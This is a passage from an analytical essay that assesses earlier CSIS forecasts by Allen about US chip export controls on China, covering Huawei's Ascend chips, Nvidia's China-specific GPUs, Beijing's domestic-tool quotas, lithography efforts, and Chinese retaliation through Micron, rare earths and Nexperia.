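In August 2023 the chairman of iFlytek, a Chinese AI company under US sanctions, told a conference that Huawei's AI chips had caught up with Nvidia's 2020 A100. iFlytek was a Huawei customer, and Huawei had sent three of its directors to work with the company. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI lab, later reportedly found that Huawei's 910C delivers about 60 percent of the performance of Nvidia's 2022 H100 on inference and is unattractive for training. Allen suspected that even the 60 percent figure overstated the chip's performance. A Beijing chip investor had told the Financial Times that the hard part was getting the chips to work together in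 a cluster, which a test of a single chip does not measure.

Much of the difficulty is software. AI developers have relied for years on Nvidia's CUDA, a set of programming tools and ready-made code, and a company that leaves Nvidia has to replace them. In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that even Huawei employees found the company's alternative, CANN, "difficult and unstable to use". According to Allen's sources, DeepSeek judged that Ascend chips with CANN were years away from being a workable alternative to Nvidia. Chinese buyers under pressure to choose domestic chips often left their Ascends underused because few models ran on them.

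Allen compares Chinese developers' move to Huawei's chips to Google's move from Nvidia chips to its own, with new software called JAX. Google's move took two to three years to show results, and Google had far more control over its developers than Huawei has over China's.

Few people seem to use Huawei's software regularly, judging by the company's own figures. It claimed 900,000 Ascend developers in September 2022 and 1.8 million in July 2023, when Nvidia was claiming 4 million for CUDA. Allen wondered how Huawei was counting. In September 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, put monthly active developers at 5,270, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The two measures must count different things, since Huawei is very unlikely to have lost 99.7 percent of its developers, but the earlier totals were probably a poor guide to how many people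 regularly used the software.

### The Ascend 950 and 960

Huawei's hardware has improved since the 910C. According to ABC News, analysts told the Associated Press in June 2026 that the Ascend 950 series was by some measures roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DT chips for inference at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Leading Chinese labs still train mostly on Nvidia chips, but they use a larger share of Chinese chips to run the finished models.

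The next generation has two versions, and Wang said the 960DT would launch in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. DT stands for "decode" (the stage of inference that produces the answer) and "training", and this version is due three quarters early, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). The announced specifications for the unreleased 960DT include 288 gigabytes of memory that can move 9.6 terabytes a second, 2.4 times as fast as the Ascend 950's, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

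Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. By September 2026 it had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems that combine many AI chips, to more than 370 customers. It had also scheduled a cloud service built on Ascend 950 clusters to open in China on 30 September and abroad on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Customers who rent a cluster avoid the work of building one, which the Beijing investor had complained about.

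Opinions differ on whether Huawei is catching up. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated in December 2025 that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap would grow to 17 times by the second half of 2027. He expected Huawei to produce 2 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2027, down from 5 percent in 2025. Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley wrote in 2026 that "the effective gap is narrowing" because of better packaging, networking and software.

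McGuire compared single chips and total output, while Chan was considering whole systems, so both could be right. McGuire's comparison matters more for self-sufficiency, because a system that makes up for weak chips by using more of them needs a large supply, and Huawei cannot meet existing demand.

### The A800, the H800 and the H20

The May report listed Nvidia's slowed-down chips as a weak point of the October 7 controls, and later evidence supports this. The controls covered chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for processing power and one for interconnect speed (the rate at which chips exchange data). American officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip for China that exceeded only one. They did not know that Nvidia builds tiny electrical fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts. Nvidia blew some of these fuses on finished A100s to slow the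 interconnect, which turned them into A800s. The H800, the equivalent version of the H100, needed only minor redesign.

Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not ban the two chips until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China over roughly that year exceeded $9 billion, though this figure includes products with little use in AI. DeepSeek used H800s to train V3, the December 2024 model that built its reputation abroad. Large-scale smuggling was rare in this period because Chinese companies could legally buy chips nearly as good as those already banned.

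Allen forecast that such chips would remain more attractive than Huawei's "for at least the next few years," but the ban came in the same month, and they soon left the legal market. The H20 that replaced them is a fairer test of his forecast. It has only about 15 percent of the H100's rated calculating speed, but its fast memory suits inference. Allen was right for the first year or so. Nvidia reportedly shipped 1 million H20s to China in 2024, as many chips as Huawei could have made from its entire stock of TSMC dies before packaging losses.

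Allen had forecast that if Washington left its export-control thresholds unchanged, Nvidia's permitted chips would fall further behind its best ones, and Chinese companies might eventually do better with Huawei's. Washington instead tightened the thresholds, which brought the point at which Huawei's chips would be the better choice closer. Huawei's 910C is much faster than Nvidia's H20 at work that depends on raw calculation, and by 2025 Nvidia's remaining advantage lay mostly in memory, software and supply.

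### The H200 and Beijing's import limits

From 2025 on, government decisions make it hard to tell what Chinese companies would have chosen. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025, then agreed that summer to let them resume in return for 15 percent of the revenue. But Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

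Much the same happened with the H200, a full-speed chip. Trump said in late 2025 that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 Washington began reviewing applications case by case. It approved ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and charged a 25 percent tariff as the chips passed through the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

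China held up Nvidia's H200 chips for months. The first deliveries arrived only in August, under Chinese import licences granted one at a time. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company could buy up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Two people told Reuters that another 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026).

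If that number is right, Beijing is pursuing self-sufficiency by keeping out roughly as many AI chips as Huawei planned to make in all of 2026, during a shortage. Huawei planned to make 1.6 million dies, enough for about 600,000 chips if each takes two dies and a quarter fail in packaging. But the number of chips kept out may be too high. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If it had sold all 600,000 in that quarter, the average price would have been $4,000, a small fraction of what an H200 costs.

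On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping H200 chips to China and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) pointed out that Washington had issued new export rules the day before. Beijing's import limits could also explain the decision.

Bernstein forecasts that Nvidia's share of AI chip sales in China will fall to 8 percent in 2026, from about 95 percent in 2022. This is weak evidence against Allen's prediction, which was about how attractive the chips would be, because market share now mostly reflects what the US and Chinese governments permit. Chinese companies still wanted H200s after the Ascend 950 was available, China's best labs still train on Nvidia hardware, and smugglers still find buyers for Nvidia's newest chips. Nvidia's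 chips remain more attractive for training. The answer is less clear for inference, where DeepSeek's order for 160,000 Ascends suggests that Huawei's chips are now good enough for a demanding customer that cannot freely buy Nvidia's.

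## Chinese chipmaking tools, subsidies and retaliation

SMIC still makes Huawei's AI chips largely on foreign machines. In the May report for CSIS, Allen thought China was unlikely to replace those machines. He expected Beijing to spend far more on trying and to waste most of the extra money.

### Why Allen expected waste

Officials who subsidise an industry usually know less than the firms do about which of them will use the money well, and well-connected firms can get money even if they would use it badly. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan dealt with both problems through export discipline, which means tying state support to a firm's success in selling abroad. Foreign buyers do not care about a supplier's political connections, so officials could use export sales to identify good firms. Those buyers also set high standards and often helped suppliers meet them.

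China relied less on export discipline, partly because World Trade Organization rules banned export subsidies. It learned mainly from foreign companies that built factories in China. Allen argued that the October 7 controls closed both routes for advanced chips. American, Japanese and Dutch toolmakers could no longer advise Chinese firms without a licence, and foreign companies would not risk depending on suppliers on the US Entity List. Chinese chipmakers were also losing customers such as Apple, which had cancelled an order for YMTC's memory chips.

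Chinese toolmakers also could not improve their machines without sales, because they needed to learn how the machines performed in busy factories. Factories preferred foreign machines that already worked, so Chinese machines could not sell until they improved. The controls gave Chinese toolmakers little help at legacy nodes, where foreign firms could still compete.

As evidence of waste, Allen noted that 3,470 Chinese chip companies closed in the first eight months of 2022, compared with 1,397 in all of 2020, and that the authorities had arrested several leaders of the national chip fund for corruption. The closures are weaker evidence than they look, because China's approach would produce many of them even if it succeeded. Allen himself says that China funded many entrants and then backed the winners, which is workable in chip design because starting a design firm is fairly cheap. His argument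 about waste is stronger for factories and toolmakers, where each failure is very expensive.

Allen also conceded that China has an advantage because its home market, unlike South Korea's or Taiwan's, is big enough for several large firms to compete in. Chinese internet companies had almost no foreign rivals at home, but competition among them still drove weak ones out of business. The same could happen among Chinese makers of chipmaking tools, but only if Chinese factories bought their tools.

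### Making factories buy Chinese

In late 2025 the Chinese government seems to have told chipmakers that at least half the tools in new production lines should be Chinese. In American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, calls this unofficial and probably unwritten guidance. His industry sources say that officials typically reject plans below 50 percent but make exceptions, especially for advanced production. Bits&Chips' *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* also reports that approval for factory expansions depends on reaching 50 percent. TrendForce reported in February 2026 that Beijing wants 70 percent for mature nodes by 2027.

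US restrictions had already forced some Chinese factories to buy domestic tools. YMTC lost access to American tools and repairs in 2022, and CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, lost access to American tools in January 2025. Both turned to the Chinese toolmakers Naura and AMEC, which gained experience in full-scale production much sooner than they otherwise would have. AMEC had about 5,000 etching chambers in use at the end of 2024. By June 2026 it had more than 8,800 chambers of all kinds on over 220 production lines, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026).

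A quota gives toolmakers the sales they lacked, but it rewards them for selling in a protected market, whereas export discipline rewards firms for selling abroad. Officials therefore learn less from those sales about how good the machines are. Where several Chinese suppliers make the same tool, factories can still choose between them, which provides some discipline.

### The 5 percent forecast

The industry executives who spoke to CSIS in 2023 doubted that Chinese firms could supply even 5 percent of the tool market at 28 nm within three years, or by about May 2026. No published figure covers all tools at that node, but several cover China as a whole.

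The most quoted estimate comes from the China Semiconductor Industry Association, which put the Chinese share of chipmaking tools at 35 percent in 2025. TrendForce (2026) noted in January that this beat an official target of 30 percent. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) describes the figure as a share of installed tools. A Korean news report, *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), gives both this measure and a lower one based on spending, which puts the Chinese share of spending on new tools at about 23 percent. The most likely reason for the gap is that Chinese machines cost less on average. The market research firms Yole and MIR also give lower figures, Yole in *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* (Yole Group, 2026) and MIR in data reported by *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (芯智讯, 2026).

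| Source | What it measures | Earlier share | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | Chinese tools in use in China | 25% (2024) | 35% |
| 이 | Spending on new tools | not given | about 23% |
| Yole Group | Chinese share of China's tool market | 8% (2021) | 23.2% |
| 芯智讯 | Spending on tools for making wafers into chips | 10% (2021) | 21% |
| 芯智讯 | Etching tools only | 10% (2021) | 37% |
| 芯智讯 | Cleaning tools only | 23% (2021) | 30% |

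The spending figures are the better test, because a share of a market normally means a share of sales. They can also give a rough estimate for 28 nm. The world spent about $18.5 billion on dry etching tools in 2024, according to CSET. China spent $49.3 billion on chip tools of every kind in 2025, which was about 37 percent of the world total, so the world spent about $133 billion. Etching tools therefore make up about 14 percent of all tool spending. If 28 nm factories buy Chinese etching tools at the average Chinese rate, these tools alone account for

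0.14 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05

or 5 percent of what those factories spend. They may buy fewer than average, since Chinese tools do better at older nodes. On the other hand, the $133 billion includes packaging and testing equipment, so etching takes more than 14 percent of a chip factory's budget. These factories also buy other Chinese tools. Naura made more than 60 percent of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on SMIC's 28 nm lines, according to TrendForce.

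The executives were almost certainly too pessimistic. Sales figures support this view. Japan's five largest toolmakers sold 12 percent less to China in the year to March 2026, their first recorded fall, even though China's total spending on tools hardly changed in 2025.

In October, Allen claimed that Chinese firms could not produce even 10 percent of the types of advanced tools needed at 7 nm. This claim is harder to check because nobody has published a count, but it looks out of date. American Affairs reports that Naura's tools are already central to multiple patterning at China's advanced factories, and that Chinese firms have also developed cleaning and measurement tools for this work.

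### What the money bought

The third national chip fund has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), more than either of the first two. Triolo says the fund has been slow to spend the money because officials became cautious after the corruption scandals and the government reorganised its oversight. One of the few investments he could identify was 450 million yuan for Piotech, which makes deposition tools. In late 2025 the government launched a venture capital fund that may eventually raise up to 1 trillion yuan for chips, AI and other technologies.

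The industry ministry oversees the chip fund, supports a wide range of firms and worries that Huawei has too much influence, while the state planning agency controls the venture fund and backs Huawei. If Triolo is right about this split, political connections still affect who gets the money, as Allen feared.

The third fund had spent too little by early 2026 to explain much of the toolmakers' growth up to 2025, and guaranteed customers are a better explanation. This fits Allen's view that extra money would do little by itself, but he underestimated how far quotas and export controls could solve the toolmakers' sales problem.

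The growth has not yet brought healthy profits. Hsiao (2026) reported in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* that nine of China's ten listed toolmakers increased their revenue by between 13.9 and 49.1 percent in the first half of 2026. Gross margins mostly did not rise with revenue, and the two largest jumps in profit came mainly from items unrelated to selling tools. Foundries have done better. Hsiao (2026) found in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* that they were running at full capacity, raising prices and making money on mature nodes, largely by selling to Chinese customers.

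Chinese toolmakers also seem to sell very little abroad. If China accounts for 37 percent of world spending on etching and cleaning tools, as it does for chipmaking tools in general, Chinese firms' home sales alone come to 11 to 14 percent of the world market. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) puts their total share at 10.2 percent. The estimates are somewhat inconsistent, since total sales cannot be smaller than home sales, but they leave little room for exports. An AMEC etching tool has reportedly entered validation at TSMC, though TSMC was also reported in 2025 to have stopped using Chinese tools in its 2 nm factories. Allen was broadly right that Chinese toolmakers would have to grow without foreign customers.

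In September 2024, Bernstein predicted that China would probably beat its "Made in China 2025" targets for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for tools and materials. Allen (2025) cited this forecast in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. Domestic tools beat the 30 percent target when measured by share of installed tools (35 percent) but missed it when measured by share of spending (23 percent). The plan's best-known goal was for China to make 70 percent of the chips it uses, but it reached only about 30 percent, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Bernstein was probably using separate, narrower targets for design and manufacturing.

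### Lithography

Chinese firms had 0.2 percent of the world lithography market in 2025, compared with 12.6 percent of the market for tools that polish wafers flat. The figure leaves out machines that a company builds only for its own use, so it could exclude some of Huawei's work.

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was supposed to finish an immersion DUV scanner for 28 nm by late 2022. Immersion scanners put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns, and SMIC uses ASML's immersion scanners to make 7 nm chips. The first Chinese immersion scanner reached SMIC in the summer of 2025, about three years late. By then the government was no longer relying on SMEE alone, and Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier, had taken the lead on immersion scanners.

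In July 2026 a source told Reuters that a state-owned company, Aishengna, had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines with teams from both firms. It planned about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Triolo had not expected this before mid-2027. But the source said the machines needed more testing and were far behind ASML's. JP Morgan analysts noted that a factory needs scanners that stay fast, reliable and precisely aligned over thousands of wafers. Alignment matters even more for the multiple patterning that 7 nm chips need.

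SMEE has since shown new scanners and says that more than 90 percent of their key components are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Such percentages depend heavily on what a company counts as a component. Chinese chipmakers still buy from ASML, which made about 16 percent of its sales in China in the first half of 2026.

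China is much further from producing EUV machines. The "Made in China 2025" roadmap expected large-scale production by 2023, but according to Reuters, China had only a prototype by December 2025 and was still years from production. Triolo says Huawei leads the project, with an optics institute in Changchun as its main partner. The prototype reportedly fires lasers at tin, which gives off EUV light. Glass lenses absorb this light, so the machine has to steer it with mirrors in a vacuum. It also has to keep tin debris off the mirrors.

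Besides a working scanner, the factory would need new light-sensitive coatings, almost flawless masks, and electron-beam machines to write the masks. Triolo found no Chinese supplier with a proven mask-writing machine for EUV. Allen's comparison with a jet airliner therefore holds up well for EUV. In Triolo's best case, Huawei's group could make small numbers of chips with EUV in 2027, but he thinks Huawei's current plans fit better with EUV not being ready by 2030. He also warns that he has seen no independent proof of the prototype's performance.

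SiCarrier's wider importance is also unclear. The company says its tools are in most of China's advanced factories, but Triolo quotes an executive at a large equipment maker who said that, as far as he knew, SMIC and Hua Hong had not adopted them in production. Triolo also questions the report that Ren Zhengfei promised 70 percent self-sufficiency by 2028, which he traces to an unofficial summary of the meeting with Xi that state media never confirmed.

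### Did the controls speed this up?

Triolo thinks the controls "added rocket fuel" to Chinese toolmaking. Without them, he argues, Chinese factories would have kept avoiding inferior Chinese tools. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell of CSIS agree that the controls "clearly accelerated" the drive for self-reliance, because they lined up what Chinese factories wanted to buy with what Chinese toolmakers were trying to build.

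In his testimony, Allen accepted that American controls, beginning with the ZTE ban, had increased China's desire for self-sufficiency, but he denied that this proves they sped up its progress. China came to dominate solar cells, and the machines that make them, without any US export controls. It also advanced rapidly in electric cars. Naura is a leading Chinese maker of equipment for both solar cells and chips. Allen thinks China has done better in solar cells than in chips mainly because chip tools are far more complex. He adds that the controls hurt Chinese toolmakers by cutting them off from American parts and expertise.

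Export controls may still have made a difference to chip tools, even though China advanced in solar cells and cars without them. Chinese car-parts suppliers had a demanding foreign customer at home, because Tesla bought more than 95 percent of the parts for its Shanghai factory locally. Chinese toolmakers had no such customer, and Allen's May report said they were stuck because factories would not buy from them. Taking away the foreign alternative is an obvious way to get factories to buy Chinese tools, even if Beijing was already fully determined to become self-sufficient.

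The timing gives Triolo some support. According to CSET, China's share of the world market for polishing tools rose from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023, nearly all of it from one company. But Chinese firms lost market share in ion implanters, which add impurities to silicon, between 2019 and 2024, and began to recover only in 2025. Lithography fits either explanation. Lithography tools are the most complex kind, as Allen would stress, and Chinese factories can still buy many of ASML's DUV scanners, so they have had less reason to switch to Chinese ones.

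The controls probably sped up the replacement of foreign tools, most clearly at memory makers that lost their American suppliers, but they did not make those factories independent. Triolo wrote in February 2026 that YMTC had an entirely Chinese production line for advanced memory, but *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) reported in November that the company was aiming for 70 percent and still needed foreign tools for its advanced chips. There is much less evidence that the controls have helped China make advanced logic chips sooner than it would have with free access to EUV.

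Allen also argued that the controls changed which tools China bought more than how much it spent. This helps explain the failure of a forecast he repeated in the May report, that South Korea would overtake China as the largest buyer of chip tools in 2024. China spent $49.6 billion that year, much of it on tools for legacy chips, and remained the largest market in 2025.

### Retaliation

Allen thought Micron would probably fail its Chinese security review, and it did. The Cyberspace Administration of China announced the result on 21 May 2023 and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying the company's products. The ban was narrower than the complete exclusion from the Chinese market that Allen had considered possible.

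Allen was less successful on rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. In 2023 he judged that China thought restrictions would do more harm than good. On 4 April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets made with them. It expanded the rules on 9 October and later suspended the expansion. Allen had left open the possibility that China would change its mind, so the new rules do not show that he misread its 2023 position.

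Allen's expectation that a crisis would quickly produce new mines and refineries looks more doubtful. Triolo, in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, wrote in early 2026 that replacements for key materials were still years away, and that the licensing system would constrain American policy for a decade. Allen's precedent was China's 2010 restriction of rare earth exports to Japan, which he said had set off a rush to develop new supplies. But by his own figures, China still had more than 60 percent of the world's mining capacity and 80 percent of its refining capacity 13 years later. He may still be right that rare earths are easier to replace than chipmaking tools, but the short-run outcome depends on which side runs out of supplies first.

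China has also moved closer to the dominance in legacy chips that Allen warned about. It now has about half of the world's capacity to make them, according to CSIS. In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from the company's Chinese plant, and carmakers in several countries ran short of basic chips. This supports Allen's warning about coercive power over the car industry, although the leverage came from a different stage of production than the one he had in mind. Nexperia made many of the affected chips on wafers in Europe and sent them to China only for packaging and testing.
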